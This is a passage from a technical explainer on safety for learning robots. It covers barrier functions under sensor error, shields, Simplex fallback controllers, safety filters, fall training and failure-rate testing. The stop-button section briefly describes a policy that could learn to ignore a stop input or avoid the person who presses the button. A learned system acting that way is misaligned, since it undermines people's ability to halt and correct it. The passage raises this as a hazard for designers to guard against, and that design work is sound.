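| 0 s | 1.00 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.30 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.37 m/s | 0.18 m | −0.02 m |
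| 1 s | 0.14 m/s | 0.07 m | −0.13 m |
| 2 s | 0.02 m/s | 0.01 m | −0.19 m |

The robot obeys the rule in every row, and its log contains no violation. It still ends up 20 cm inside the forbidden zone, 10 cm from the wall instead of the required 30. If the required distance had been 15 cm, it would have hit the wall. The theorem is correct, but it applies to the margin the software calculates, which matches the true margin only if the sensor is right.

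Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, produced the same failure on a real machine. They drove a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled platform, at 1 m/s towards a limit 2 m from the origin, using an onboard camera to estimate its position. With an ordinary barrier function, the estimated position stayed within the limit while the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. They then made the filter allow for an error of up to 0.4 m, a bound they chose by comparing the camera's estimates with a motion-capture system, and both positions stayed within the limit. They tested only one simple manoeuvre, so the result shows that the correction can work but not how often it does.

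The delivery robot could allow for a sensor error in a similar way by obeying

v ≤ 2 · (measured margin − 0.2 m)

If the error can go either way, the robot now stops with a true margin of anything from 0 to 0.4 m. In tight places, this allowance makes the rule impossible to follow. A robot 0.5 m wide in the middle of a 1.3 m doorway has 0.4 m free on each side, which is a margin of 0.1 m. After subtracting the allowance, the software calculates a margin of −0.1 m on both sides and commands the robot to move away from both door posts at once. A larger allowance can also make a controller's commands erratic. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a barrier function with added robustness tolerates small errors in the estimated state, but warns that too much robustness makes the commands fluctuate drastically in response to tiny changes.

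### A shield that plans ahead

Some safety rules are about order and timing rather than distance, such as "after a collision, don't move until a person has confirmed that it is safe". Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "next" and "until". An algorithm can then use the rules and a rough model of the surroundings to build a shield, a fixed program that allows only actions after which the robot can still obey the rules.

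*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a hot-water tank. A controller learns to save energy by choosing when to open and close the inflow valve. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, the outflow is 0 to 1 litre a second, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time to limit wear.

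The algorithm treats this as a game between the controller and its surroundings. In each step, the surroundings change the water level within the limits of the model, and the controller chooses a valve setting. The game for the tank has 602 states. The algorithm finds all the states from which the controller can obey the rules forever, whatever the surroundings do, and the shield blocks every action that might leave them. For example, the shield doesn't let the controller open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 more litres. When the level is low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres.

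Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if the surroundings could then behave in a way that is consistent with the model and breaks a rule. This can still be stricter than everyday conditions require. For example, if the inflow is usually 1 litre a second, opening the valve at 94 litres would nearly always be harmless.

The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. Suppose a plumber fits a wider pipe that delivers 3 litres a second. The shield still lets the controller open the valve when the tank holds 93 litres, 9 litres flow in, and the tank overflows. In the game, the controller wins if its surroundings behave in a way the model rules out, because the shield only has to work in the world its designers described.

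A designer can place the shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. If the shield comes after the learner, the designer also has to decide what reward the learner gets when an action is replaced. A penalty discourages the unsafe choice but doesn't guarantee that the finished policy contains no unsafe choices. If the unsafe choice instead earns the reward of the safe action that replaced it, the learner may keep making it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. A year without a broken rule is therefore not a reason to remove the shield, because the shield may be what prevented the violations.

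### A simple controller in reserve

A barrier function corrects commands one at a time. In the Simplex architecture, a simple, verified controller instead takes over completely from a complex, unverified one. A decision module, which must also be verified, watches the system and switches between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the idea to about 20 years earlier, well before today's neural-network policies.

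*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the trusted controller doesn't have to be good at the task. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs only one manoeuvre, rolling and pulling up. The complex controller can even be a human pilot.

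The decision module has to switch while the trusted controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls states where this is possible recoverable, and describes a common way to set the switching point, which is to shrink the region of recoverable states by the furthest the system can move in one time step. For the delivery robot, full braking would make a good trusted controller. On a dry floor, the robot needs 0.45 m to stop from full speed, including the response delay. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.1 m between checks, so the module has to switch at 0.55 m.

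In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built such a system for a parcel robot with a top speed of 1 m/s. A policy trained by reinforcement learning steers the robot along a path on a pavement 2 m wide, and the robot may stray at most 1 m from the path. The trusted controller is a standard geometric method that steers towards a point further along the path. Jäger and colleagues simulated this controller from many starting positions and recorded how far the robot strayed before it returned to the path.

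This decision depends on the robot's heading as well as its distance from the path. The robot can turn at up to 0.5 radians a second, so at its full speed of 1 m/s its tightest curve has a radius of 1/0.5 = 2 m. If it is 0.5 m from the path and points 45 degrees away from it, even the tightest turn back carries it another 2 · (1 − cos 45°) = 0.59 m outwards, which breaks the 1 m limit. At 30 degrees, the same turn carries it only 0.27 m further out, so it stays within the limit.

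Handing control back takes care too, because rapid switching can make a robot unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. Jäger and colleagues' decision module therefore gives the learned policy control only if two conditions hold:

- the policy's next action would keep the robot in the safe region
- a minimum time has passed since the trusted controller took over

They report that the robot stayed safe in simulation and performed about as well as established methods, and they support this with preliminary field tests. But a controller can respect its limit and still be unsafe if the limit is wrong. Their limit lets the robot's centre be 1 m from the path, which puts half its body over the kerb if the path runs down the middle of the pavement.

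Verifying a trusted controller in advance is often the hardest part of the work. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace this verification with checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the trusted backup. They prove that the architecture is safe even when the controllers sometimes issue unsafe commands, and apply it to groups of F-16 aircraft that must not collide.

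### Construction and self-regulation compared

Barrier functions, shields and Simplex controllers also use measurements, but they count as safety by construction because engineers decide in advance how measurements are turned into limits. The table's right-hand column describes robots that rely on learned warnings and responses.

| | Safety by construction | Learned self-regulation |
|---|---|---|
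| What must be known beforehand | The hazard, how the robot moves, and the largest sensor error | What counts as harm, with examples or a safe way to collect them |
| Hazards covered | Those the designers listed and the sensors can measure | Also unlisted ones, if they resemble earlier trouble or upset a prediction |
| Evidence for the claim | A proof or a test of a fixed function, under stated assumptions | Failure rates from trials, valid for the version tested |
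| How it fails | An assumption is false while the rule still appears to hold | It misses a danger, raises false alarms or avoids harmless places |
| When conditions change | The limit stays the same, even if it no longer fits | The robot can adjust, but its judgement is weakest just after the change |

The fixed speed limit is clearly better when the obstacle is a plain wall and the sensor works. It protects the robot from its first day without any collisions, whereas Gandhi and colleagues' drone had to crash thousands of times to learn. But a laser scanner's beam may pass through a glass door, so that the scanner measures 3 m of free space and the speed limit lets the robot drive into the door at full speed. A robot that has learned from collisions with glass, as the drone did, has a better chance of avoiding the door.

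A proof covers any policy placed behind the filter, even one that later changes, but only while the proof's assumptions hold. A trial requires no assumption about why the robot behaves safely, but its results cover only the conditions and software version tested. Because proofs and trials have different weaknesses, engineers have good reason to combine them.

### What the fixed layer cost three robots

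The simplest combination runs a learned policy within a fixed safety limit. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* with a Franka arm working next to a person. The policies had learned each task from 50 demonstrations. The arm had to sort blocks, putting red ones into a box while a person took green ones from the same table. It also had to take blocks from a person's hand and bring a fork to the mouth of a printed face.

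Their safety filter calculates every place the person could reach, given limits on human speed and acceleration, sensor delay and measurement error. It then checks whether the arm could still stop in time. If not, the arm brakes along the path it was already following. For sorting, the arm must be stationary wherever contact is possible. The other tasks require contact, so they have energy limits instead: 0.265 joules for a hand that can move freely, 0.014 joules for a hand that might get trapped, and 0.001 joules for an eye. If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 4 kg, those limits correspond to speeds of 36, 8 and 2 cm/s.

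| Task | Success without filter | Success with filter | Time in violation without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, vision-language-action model | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding | 63% | 63% | 85% |

The filter removed all violations and barely lowered the success rate. With 30 runs per setting, a difference of 3 percentage points is a single run. Without the filter, every run contained a violation. A violation occurs whenever the arm and the person could reach the same place while the arm has more energy than the limit allows, whether or not the arm hits the person.

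Römer and colleagues also tried a barrier function in the sorting task, and the success rate fell to 43%. When the person came near, the barrier function pushed the arm aside into positions that the demonstrations had never covered, and the policy often couldn't recover. A fixed limit can therefore cause a distribution shift for the policy. Braking on the path avoids this because the arm stays in positions like those in the demonstrations.

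The braking filter also has drawbacks. In simulation, adding it lowered average success over three tasks from 91% to 70%, mainly because the software had to convert the policy's commands into joint movements that the filter could check. The braking itself didn't lower success any further, while the barrier function reduced it to 4%. An arm that can only brake also can't get round an object that stays in its way, a problem Römer and colleagues leave for later work.

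A filter based on a barrier function interfered less with the task in an experiment with a small SO-101 arm. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, had the arm place objects on a table while a bottle or a box got in its way. The filter encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and keeps them apart from another ellipsoid around the hazard, which a camera tracks. In 16 runs with the filter, the arm touched the hazard 3 times and completed 11 placements, compared with 11 touches and 13 placements in 16 runs without it. These differences are only rough estimates of the filter's effect, because there were few runs and the hazard was moved by hand.

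The three remaining contacts fit Agarwal's account of the guarantee's limits. The theorem assumes a stationary hazard of known shape and a controller that reacts continuously. The actual filter estimates the shape from a camera image, updates the hazard's position every fifth step and leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected. In a simulated version, the software mislabeled the hazard in 6 of 624 runs and guarded a different object. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the filter carries out the policy's original command. That seems a poor choice, since the arm loses protection when it is most constrained. A Simplex arrangement would give the arm a fallback, even if it only braked.

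Better training can recover performance lost to a safety filter without loosening the filter. In *SAGE* (2026), simulated robots carry a load together. Adding a barrier filter to an existing learning method cut collision steps from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand but lowered success from 67.3% to 59.3%. New training methods under the same filter raised success to 71.0%, with 0.5 collision steps per thousand. In the simulations of *VLPSA* (2026), by contrast, filtering itself raised overall task success, though not in every group of tasks.

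### Learning that may only tighten the limit

A robot can also learn about the limit itself. The danger is that it learns the wrong thing, for instance that it can brake harder than it really can. One safeguard is to let learning make a limit stricter but never more lenient. For the delivery robot and the wall, that could mean

v ≤ min(2, c) · (measured margin − e), with e ≥ 0

The robot learns the constant c from its own braking, and e is a learned correction for sensor error. After a near miss on a wet floor, the robot might lower c to 1, which halves its speed limit at any margin. If it later estimates c at 2.5 after a run of good stops, the minimum keeps the constant at 2.

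The correction e can compensate for the faulty sensor in the worked example. Comparing the sensor's readings with the wheels' movement wouldn't reveal the fault, because when the robot drives 10 cm towards a wall, the reading also falls by 10 cm. Suppose, however, that the robot parks every evening at a charger exactly 0.50 m from a wall. If the sensor reads 0.70 m there, the software sets e to 0.2 m, and from then on the robot keeps its distance. If the sensor reads 0.40 m, e stays at zero.

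The learned rule permits only speeds that the fixed rule also permits, so the original proof remains valid however badly the learning goes. For this hazard, a learning mistake can only delay the robot. The fixed rule is still unsafe on a wet floor, though, so the robot's protection there depends on its learned constant.

Tightening a limit to reduce one hazard can increase another. A robot that slows down near walls, for example, may stay in the path of a trolley for longer. Several tightened limits can also contradict each other, as in the doorway where the robot had to move away from both posts. If a robot can only tighten its limits, a few misleading near misses may slow it down until somebody resets the limits, which raises the question of who may approve a changed controller.

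The safety limit can also be the learned part. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a delivery robot whose barrier function is a neural network trained on synthetic warehouse data. Engineers added a fixed buffer around every obstacle. With this safety filter, the robot completed all ten obstacle layouts, while the best planner without it completed seven. The learned barrier value occasionally dropped slightly below zero, where safety is no longer guaranteed, but the buffer left enough room for the robot to recover without a collision. Ten layouts are too few to measure how often the buffer is enough.

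*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the neural network on situations in which it proposed something unsafe. It also returns control to the network when conditions allow, whereas in the original Simplex design the trusted controller keeps control for good once it has taken over. The trusted controller can then protect the system while the network learns to trigger it less often.

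### The stop command comes first

Suppose someone presses the stop button while the delivery robot is crossing the landing. The robot's fear model rates the landing as dangerous, so its learned self-protection favours driving on to the corridor. The robot must stop anyway, because the person may have seen something the sensors missed, such as a child's scarf caught in a wheel. People also press the button because they doubt the robot's judgement, so that judgement must not be able to overrule the stop.

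A sensible order of authority is the external stop command first, then the fixed limits, then reflexes and learned recovery, and finally the task policy. Reflexes must respect the fixed limits because an arm that pulls back from one person could otherwise swing into another at full speed.

The button should act directly on the drives or on a small separate controller. If it were only an input to the policy, the network could learn to ignore it. Even with separate wiring, if every stop makes the robot miss a delivery and lose reward, it may learn to avoid the corridor where the person with the button works. Leaving interrupted runs out of the training data weakens this incentive, but designers should still check whether the robot's routes change after a few stops.

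Designers have to decide in advance what "stop" means for each machine, since cutting the power suits a wheeled robot but not an arm holding a pan of hot oil. People should also be able to push aside a robot that has stopped in front of an emergency exit, which they can't do if its brakes lock the wheels.

The robot also shouldn't decide for itself when an external stop is over. Rizwan, in *Enhancing robot autonomy*, sorts the safety behaviour of a medicine delivery robot into four classes: adapting, for example by slowing down; recovering through a special manoeuvre; stopping until the hazard has gone; and stopping permanently. The first three suit hazards that the robot can measure, but a pressed button should lead to a stop that only a person can release. For measurable hazards, Rizwan combines a fast safety monitor with a slower planner that looks for another way to finish the job. In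 one of four test situations, the monitor stopped the robot and backed it away, but the planner found no other route, and the delivery failed.

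## Why a robot can rarely afford to learn from its own damage

The fixed limits in the previous section leave a robot free to learn inside them, but it can rarely rely on its own accidents for lessons, valuable as those would seem. However good its learning algorithm is, it has to fall at least once before it can learn from falling. If the delivery robot breaks when it falls down the stairs, it can't use the lesson. If it lands on somebody and survives, it can learn from the fall, but nobody would agree to let it learn that way.

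Gandhi and colleagues' drone had a protective hull, and the game-playing agents that learned to avoid catastrophes got a new life after each one. A 40 kg robot on a staircase has no such hull, and it doesn't get a new body after a fall.

### Measuring wear by wearing out

Slow damage, such as a gearbox wearing out over years, gives a robot more time to react than sudden damage does. In the preprint *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, Maass (2026) argues that this time is less useful than it seems. He considers a single robot with one body. Its makers fix the policy before anyone knows how tough that body is, and nobody retrains it afterwards. Only a small memory changes while the robot works.

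The body wears according to

M_next = M − d/κ

M is how much of the body remains, and d is the wear from the current work. This wear also depends on how worn the body already is. κ is the body's resistance to wear. A body with half the resistance wears twice as fast doing the same work, and the robot doesn't know how resistant its own body is.

Suppose normal work wears 1% off a tough arm every month and 2% off a weak one. If the robot's sensor needs a difference of 5 percentage points to tell them apart, the robot takes five months to learn which kind of arm it has, and by then a weak arm has lost 10%. Lighter work slows the wear but doesn't reduce how much a weak arm loses before the robot can identify it. At a fifth of the load, the difference takes 25 months to reach 5 points, and by then a weak arm has again lost 10%.

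A robot with a more sensitive sensor can learn from less damage. If it could detect a difference of half a point, a weak arm would lose only 1% before the robot detected the weakness. Maass acknowledges this limit on his argument. In one of his simulations, the robot's noisy signal explained at most 4% of the variation in wear resistance. Once he removed the noise and the individual differences in sensitivity, the signal explained 63 to 75%. The argument therefore applies to bodies that measure their own wear badly. A manufacturer can partly avoid the problem if it can fit a good wear gauge or send a technician to open the gearbox.

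### A pain signal that stops with the work

The signal in Maass's model grows with the load and with the wear already present. It reflects only the robot's current job, so the robot can easily tell which job is causing it. But the signal from a harmful job stops when the robot switches to another.

In each period, the robot chooses the most productive work that keeps the total felt cost below a ceiling. If it has no record of a job's felt cost, it assumes zero. A warehouse robot, for example, might have three possible jobs and a ceiling of 0.4. Lifting crates earns 10 points a month and has a felt cost of 0.9, pushing trolleys earns 8 points with a felt cost of 0.7, and scanning shelves earns 6 points with a felt cost of 0.1. For brevity, the robot in this example does one job a month, whereas Maass lets it divide its time.

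| Month | Remembers every job | Remembers only last month | Remembers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crates | Crates | Crates |
| 2 | Trolleys | Trolleys | Crates |
| 3 | Shelves | Crates | Crates |
| 4 | Shelves | Trolleys | Crates |

In month 2, the first robot moves to the trolleys rather than the shelves, because both jobs look harmless and the trolleys pay more. It reaches the shelves, the gentlest job, only after the other two have harmed it. The robot that remembers one month never reaches the shelves, because by month 3 it has lost its record of the crates and they look harmless again. The robot without memory doesn't benefit from the signal, since it chooses its work before the signal arrives and has forgotten the signal by the next choice.

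Maass's most detailed simulation, of a human floor layer's knee, shows the same pattern. Simulated workers who remembered only the latest signal went back to heavy kneeling work an average of 6.6 times in a career, while those who kept their memory of the signal never went back.

### When the signal is worth having

Maass gives three conditions that must all hold for the signal to be worthwhile. One is that the threat must be unpredictable for the individual. If the same total load wears out every robot's wheel bearings, the manufacturer can print in the manual when to replace them. But if the manufacturer knows only that 9% of robots have a hidden defect, it can't tell which ones have it.

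Learning from damage is also worthwhile only if the robot can avoid the threat afterwards with little loss and would lose a lot by ignoring it. Suppose each incident loses the robot 100 points, and heavy work carries a 1% monthly risk of an incident. After the first incident, the monthly risk rises to 14% if the robot continues heavy work, but stays at 1% if it switches to light work. Switching then saves (0.14 − 0.01) × 100 = 13 points a month on average, so it is worthwhile if the robot gives up less than 13 points of monthly output. A robot that has already earned all the points it can has little reason to switch, because it no longer has much to lose by breaking down.

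Maass doesn't claim that these conditions are sufficient, only that the signal is useless if one of them fails.

### A care robot, a rover and a fleet

He then simulated three kinds of machine. The care robot lifts patients until wear ends its certification. The rover's wear follows directly from its load, so the threat is predictable. In the fleet, each machine chooses among eight similar classes of work, one of which it can't tolerate. The first incident reveals which one, and after the third, the machine is written off. The table gives average service life in months for fixed responses that involve no training. "Blind caution" means sparing the body from the start without reading any signal.

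| | No signal | Blind caution | Signal only | Signal and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot | 51.5 | 167.5 | 323.3 | 289.2 |
| Rover | 120 | 301 | 316 | 318 |
| Fleet machine | 75 | 86 | 76 | 100 or more |

The care robot lasts more than six times as long with the signal as without it, and almost twice as long as it does with blind caution. Adding memory then shortens its life by 34 months, because memory only makes this robot more cautious than it needs to be. The robot can already calculate from its motor signals how hard every job will be on it, including jobs it has never done, so it can find the gentlest work at once.

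Blind caution alone accounts for 181.2 of the 195.8 months the rover gains. The signal adds little information about which part to spare, because the first month's readings usually show that already and later readings repeat it.

Memory matters most in the fleet, where a machine must keep avoiding one class of work long after the incident. The 100-month figure is a minimum because the simulation stopped there. Maass also trained policies for this fleet by reinforcement learning. With both the signal and the memory, the typical policy wrote off 15% of its machines, compared with 55% without the signal and 53% without the memory.

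Maass built this fleet to meet his three conditions, so it suits the theory very well. Every machine in the main test had a defect. When only 9% did, the signal's benefit depended on a training setting. The signal lowered write-offs among the defective machines from 0.76 to 0.61 with one setting and made almost no difference with the other. The rise in risk after a first incident comes from field data on computer hard drives, which, unlike robots, don't lift, walk or fall.

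This is a simulation study by a single author, and nobody has tested its predictions on a physical robot. Maass registered his predictions beforehand and reports several that failed. He also notes that his corrections to the simulations tended to favour the effect he was looking for, a pattern he associates with motivated debugging. The care robot's minimum workload, which determines how far it can spare itself, comes from a disability-insurance rule, not from measurements of a care robot.

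### Early caution beats learning in the knee model

The floor layer's knee raises a more basic doubt about learning from damage. These are the averages over 2,000 simulated bodies:

| | Works until age | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, no signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Latest signal only | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Signal and memory | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Sparing from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

Workers who spared their knees from the first day worked almost two years longer than those who learned from pain, but produced less. A better-tuned plan removes that disadvantage. Maass fitted fixed plans to one group of simulated bodies and tested them on another, and the plan with the highest output reached 37.0, at about the same working age as the learners.

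He excludes such plans from his main comparison because a newcomer to the trade doesn't know which work is gentlest. That is reasonable for an animal or an isolated worker, but less convincing for a robot, whose manufacturer can measure the load of each job and install the results before delivery. A cautious machine therefore seems the right comparison for robots, and by that standard the signal helps the care robot a great deal and the rover very little.

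A rule can also make the pain signal unnecessary. When Maass limited kneeling for every simulated worker, those who learned from pain worked about a year less on average than those without the signal, and 44% of those who learned from pain lost working time.

### Avoided places never get a second chance

A robot that survives and remembers its damage can have the same problem as the overly fearful robots described earlier, because it gathers no evidence about a corridor it avoids.

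A learner that pursues what looks good and avoids what looks bad develops a lasting bias known as the hot stove effect. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) explains that such a learner discovers its mistake when it overrates a corridor, because it keeps going there, but if it underrates one, it stays away and the error remains. He proves that the bias persists even when the learner still visits the bad-looking option, but less often.

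Suppose 100 robots each use a harmless ramp, with a 2% chance of a false danger signal on every trip. If a robot never returns after one such signal, about 87 of the robots will have given up the ramp within 100 trips.

*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (2016) defines an agent as optimal if, from some point on, it avoids all unpleasant signals. That definition gives the agent no reason to check whether an old danger has gone.

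Maass's memory rule does allow a robot's avoidance of a place to weaken. It permanently stores the strongest danger signal from the place and subtracts a safety record, which grows with each uneventful visit and otherwise fades. Suppose the remembered danger is 0.8, each safe visit adds 0.1 to the safety record, and the record loses 5% of its value at every step. If a person leads the robot through a corridor five times, the safety record reaches about 0.45 and avoidance drops to 0.35. If the robot then stays away for ten steps, avoidance rises to 0.53 without any new accident. A few supervised visits therefore have a lasting effect only if the robot keeps using the corridor by itself.

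The robot can make retests less risky by slowing down. At 0.2 m/s it needs about 5 cm to stop on a dry floor, including its response time, so it can inspect a new stair gate without much risk. Wear is harder to retest, because a damaged arm's success with a light parcel is poor evidence that it can lift a heavy parcel again.

### Caution installed at the factory

Since early caution did so well in Maass's knee model, the obvious remedy is to build caution into the robot before delivery. Innate reflexes do this for edges and hard contacts, and a table of loads per job could do it for wear. Better starting knowledge also reduced the need for memory in the model. When workers began with realistic estimates of the harm from jobs they had never done, memory's share of the total benefit fell from 76% to 60%, and it fell to zero when those estimates were somewhat too high.

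The factory can't supply knowledge of the individual machine. Equal caution in all work extended the life of the machines in Maass's fleet by only 15% and reduced their output by 10%, because each machine still spent time on the one class of work it couldn't tolerate. Innate caution, like the fixed limits, covers only the hazards that the designers thought of.

### Falling thousands of times in a simulator

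A robot can have accidents in a simulator without being damaged, and humanoids have become the main test of how much robots can learn this way. Humanoids fall easily, and one bad fall can destroy a camera or a hand. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a protective policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. They recorded 81,920 falls by making a simulated robot stumble in six ways, including slips, trips, pushes and delayed commands, often combining several.

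A small neural network learned from these recordings to recognise a fall that the robot can no longer prevent. In one version, Meng and colleagues labelled the last 0.2 seconds before impact as falling and the first two thirds of each recording as safe. They left out the part in between, where it was unclear whether the robot could still recover. The network gave an average of 0.41 seconds of warning, with false alarms in 0.06% of stable states.

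After the alarm, a second policy takes over and controls the fall to limit damage. Its training penalised forces on the head and hands 1,000 times as heavily as forces on the shins and shoulders, and also penalised overloaded joints. In over 5,000 simulated falls, Meng and colleagues compared this policy with letting the robot keep trying to walk and with "damping mode", in which the joints only resist movement.

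| | Keeps walking | Damping mode | Protective policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak contact force | 4,036 N | 3,138 N | 1,279 N |
| Peak joint torque | 613 N·m | 304 N·m | 132 N·m |
| Contacts with head or hands | 99% | 56% | 0.7% |

The headline 68% reduction in contact force is relative to the robot that keeps walking. Compared with damping mode, the stronger baseline, the reduction is 59%. On the physical robot, the impulse of the impact, which is force multiplied by time, was 22% lower than in damping mode. The simulated reduction in impulse was 18%, although the measure was defined differently there. The physical result supports the simulation on impulse, but doesn't confirm the much larger reductions in force and torque.

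A simulator can also replay the same moment repeatedly, which is impossible with a physical robot. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained humanoids to do flips and to respond when one goes wrong. The robot can finish the flip, abort it and land on its feet, or fall while protecting its head and hands. To learn which options are still possible, the software saves a moment in mid-air and replays it under different policies. With the random variations at four times their normal size, the robot's head hit the ground in 62% of simulated runs when it kept trying to finish, 17% under the abort policy and 4% under the protective fall policy. Ju and colleagues generated all their failures in simulation because hardware failures are expensive, and they warn that at these speeds even a learned safe fall can do serious damage.

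Robots can also learn to fall by copying people. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) combined a small number of human examples with reinforcement learning, and they report lower impact forces on a physical G1 robot. But human falls are an imperfect model. A person may put out a hand and accept a broken wrist to save the head, whereas a commercial robot with a broken wrist has to stop work, as Meng and colleagues point out in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They let a simulated robot explore many ways of falling and keep those that suited its own body. In one of these, the robot turned its waist by 180 degrees, which no person could do.

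Training in simulation covers only the conditions in the simulator. Meng and colleagues' policy works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, although they note that stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage. Azulay, Xu and colleagues address this with a depth camera in *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026). They took nine human recovery movements recorded on flat ground and let simulated robots adapt them to slopes, rough ground and stairs. The resulting policy also worked on a physical G1 without further training. The robot can reach for a step to break its fall if the camera detects the step in time.

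The damage itself is harder to simulate. Meng and colleagues' software calculated forces and torques but did not simulate parts cracking. It also produced very large false forces where neighbouring parts of the simulated body overlapped, and the researchers had to exclude these from the training signal. Their policy learned to protect only the robot. The reward has no term for harm to people, so a fall that protects the camera could do more harm to a child standing where the robot lands.

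Physical practice can fill some of these gaps if a fall does little damage. In *Robot Crash Course* (2025), Strauch, Müller and colleagues trained a two-legged robot in simulation to make controlled, soft falls, then demonstrated them on the real robot. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), a humanoid with protective padding fell repeatedly without structural damage. The padding serves the same purpose as the drone's hull. But if a robot learns to land on its padded knees, the same policy may be dangerous for it without the pads.

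### Pooling experience across a fleet

If robots average one serious fall per 50 years of operation, most will never have one, but a fleet of 96 will have about two a year. The other 95 robots could then learn from each fall. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) shows that such sharing works for ordinary failures. Up to 96 two-armed AgiBot G2 robots practised tasks such as packing a phone and its accessories into a box, and all contributed to one shared policy.

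When a run fails, the software takes up to three seconds of observations from just before the end and searches successful runs, including those of other robots, for similar moments. It then trains the policy more often on what the robots did at those moments, and never trains it to imitate the failed run. The success rate for phone packaging rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had collected no training data.

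The failures helped to direct the learning. In a test with 16 robots, the success rate was 86.7% with the search and 64.2% when the software sampled successful runs evenly. Small fleets gained less. With eight robots, the policy became worse than its starting version on two of the five tasks, possibly because the robots had too few successful runs to match the variety of failures.

All this experience was safe and easy to collect. A badly packed phone harms nobody, and a person can reset the table and record whether the run succeeded. The method also needs an earlier success in the same situation. If every robot that slips on the wet landing falls, the search finds nothing to copy. The test robots were the same model as the others, so the results don't show that a lesson would help a robot with a different body. Sharing also can't reveal which class of work a particular machine in Maass's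 fleet can't tolerate, because the defect differs from machine to machine.

Data from a serious accident might never reach the rest of the fleet. The 96-robot system sends each run to the training computers only after the run has ended and a person has labelled it. If a robot's control process crashes partway through, the unfinished record is lost. That is sensible for phone packaging, where a new run takes a few minutes, but a fleet meant to learn from falls would have to send its data continuously, so that the record gets out before the robot hits the ground.

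### Near misses

A near miss leaves the robot intact and happens more often than the accident it resembles. In Maass's simulated fleet, a machine's first incident serves as a near miss. A simple rule to avoid the class of work that caused it kept every machine in service until the end of the simulation, while 57% of the machines without the rule became write-offs. The rule would save no machines if the first incident destroyed them.

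The robot also has to recognise that a near miss is bad. *Learning from Fleet Experience* labels each run only as a success or a failure. An arm that almost drops the phone but still packs it gets the same label as one that never fumbles, so its clumsy movements can become examples to imitate. Meng and colleagues labelled stumbles as safe if the robot recovered. That suits their purpose, because the protective policy shouldn't throw the robot to the ground whenever it trips. But a robot trained only on those labels wouldn't learn to slow down on a floor where it keeps tripping.

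A robot can learn about a danger before it is damaged if it records how close it came to harm, as well as whether harm occurred. The delivery robot that stopped 2 cm from the stairs instead of 5 cm completed its delivery, and the 3 cm difference was the only sign that its brakes were weaker than expected. This works for stopping distances because the margin shrinks before it disappears. But a robot whose scanner can't detect a glass door gets no such warning before its first collision.

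## Testing and approving a robot that changes after delivery

A robot that learns from its near misses will eventually drive differently from how it drove when it was tested. Suppose the delivery robot passed its tests with a policy that always takes the corner at the landing slowly. It then learns to take the corner faster, which saves time and has never caused trouble. The old test results are still correct for the original policy, but they don't cover the faster turn.

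Small software changes can also have effects in unexpected places. Retraining a neural network on corridors can change what the robot does at the stairs, much as further training made the game-playing agents forget old disasters. An engineer who swaps a wheel for an identical one, by contrast, can reasonably assume that the brakes still work as before.

### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

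e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per 1,000 hours, which isn't very reassuring if a failure can kill someone. Showing a rate below one in a million hours requires about 3 million failure-free hours. That would take one robot running day and night 342 years, or a thousand robots 125 days. A single failure during testing raises the total to about 4.7 million hours, even if the failure was bad luck.

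Testers can pool the thousand robots' hours only if the robots run the same controller in comparable conditions. If each robot adapts online, the controllers soon differ, and the 3,000 hours each robot collects in 125 days support a failure-rate bound of only one per 1,000 hours. Weekly updates for the whole fleet are also too frequent. A thousand robots collect 168,000 hours in a week, so the bound for each version is about 18 times the target. If the 125 days fall in summer, the test also provides no evidence about ice on the loading ramp.

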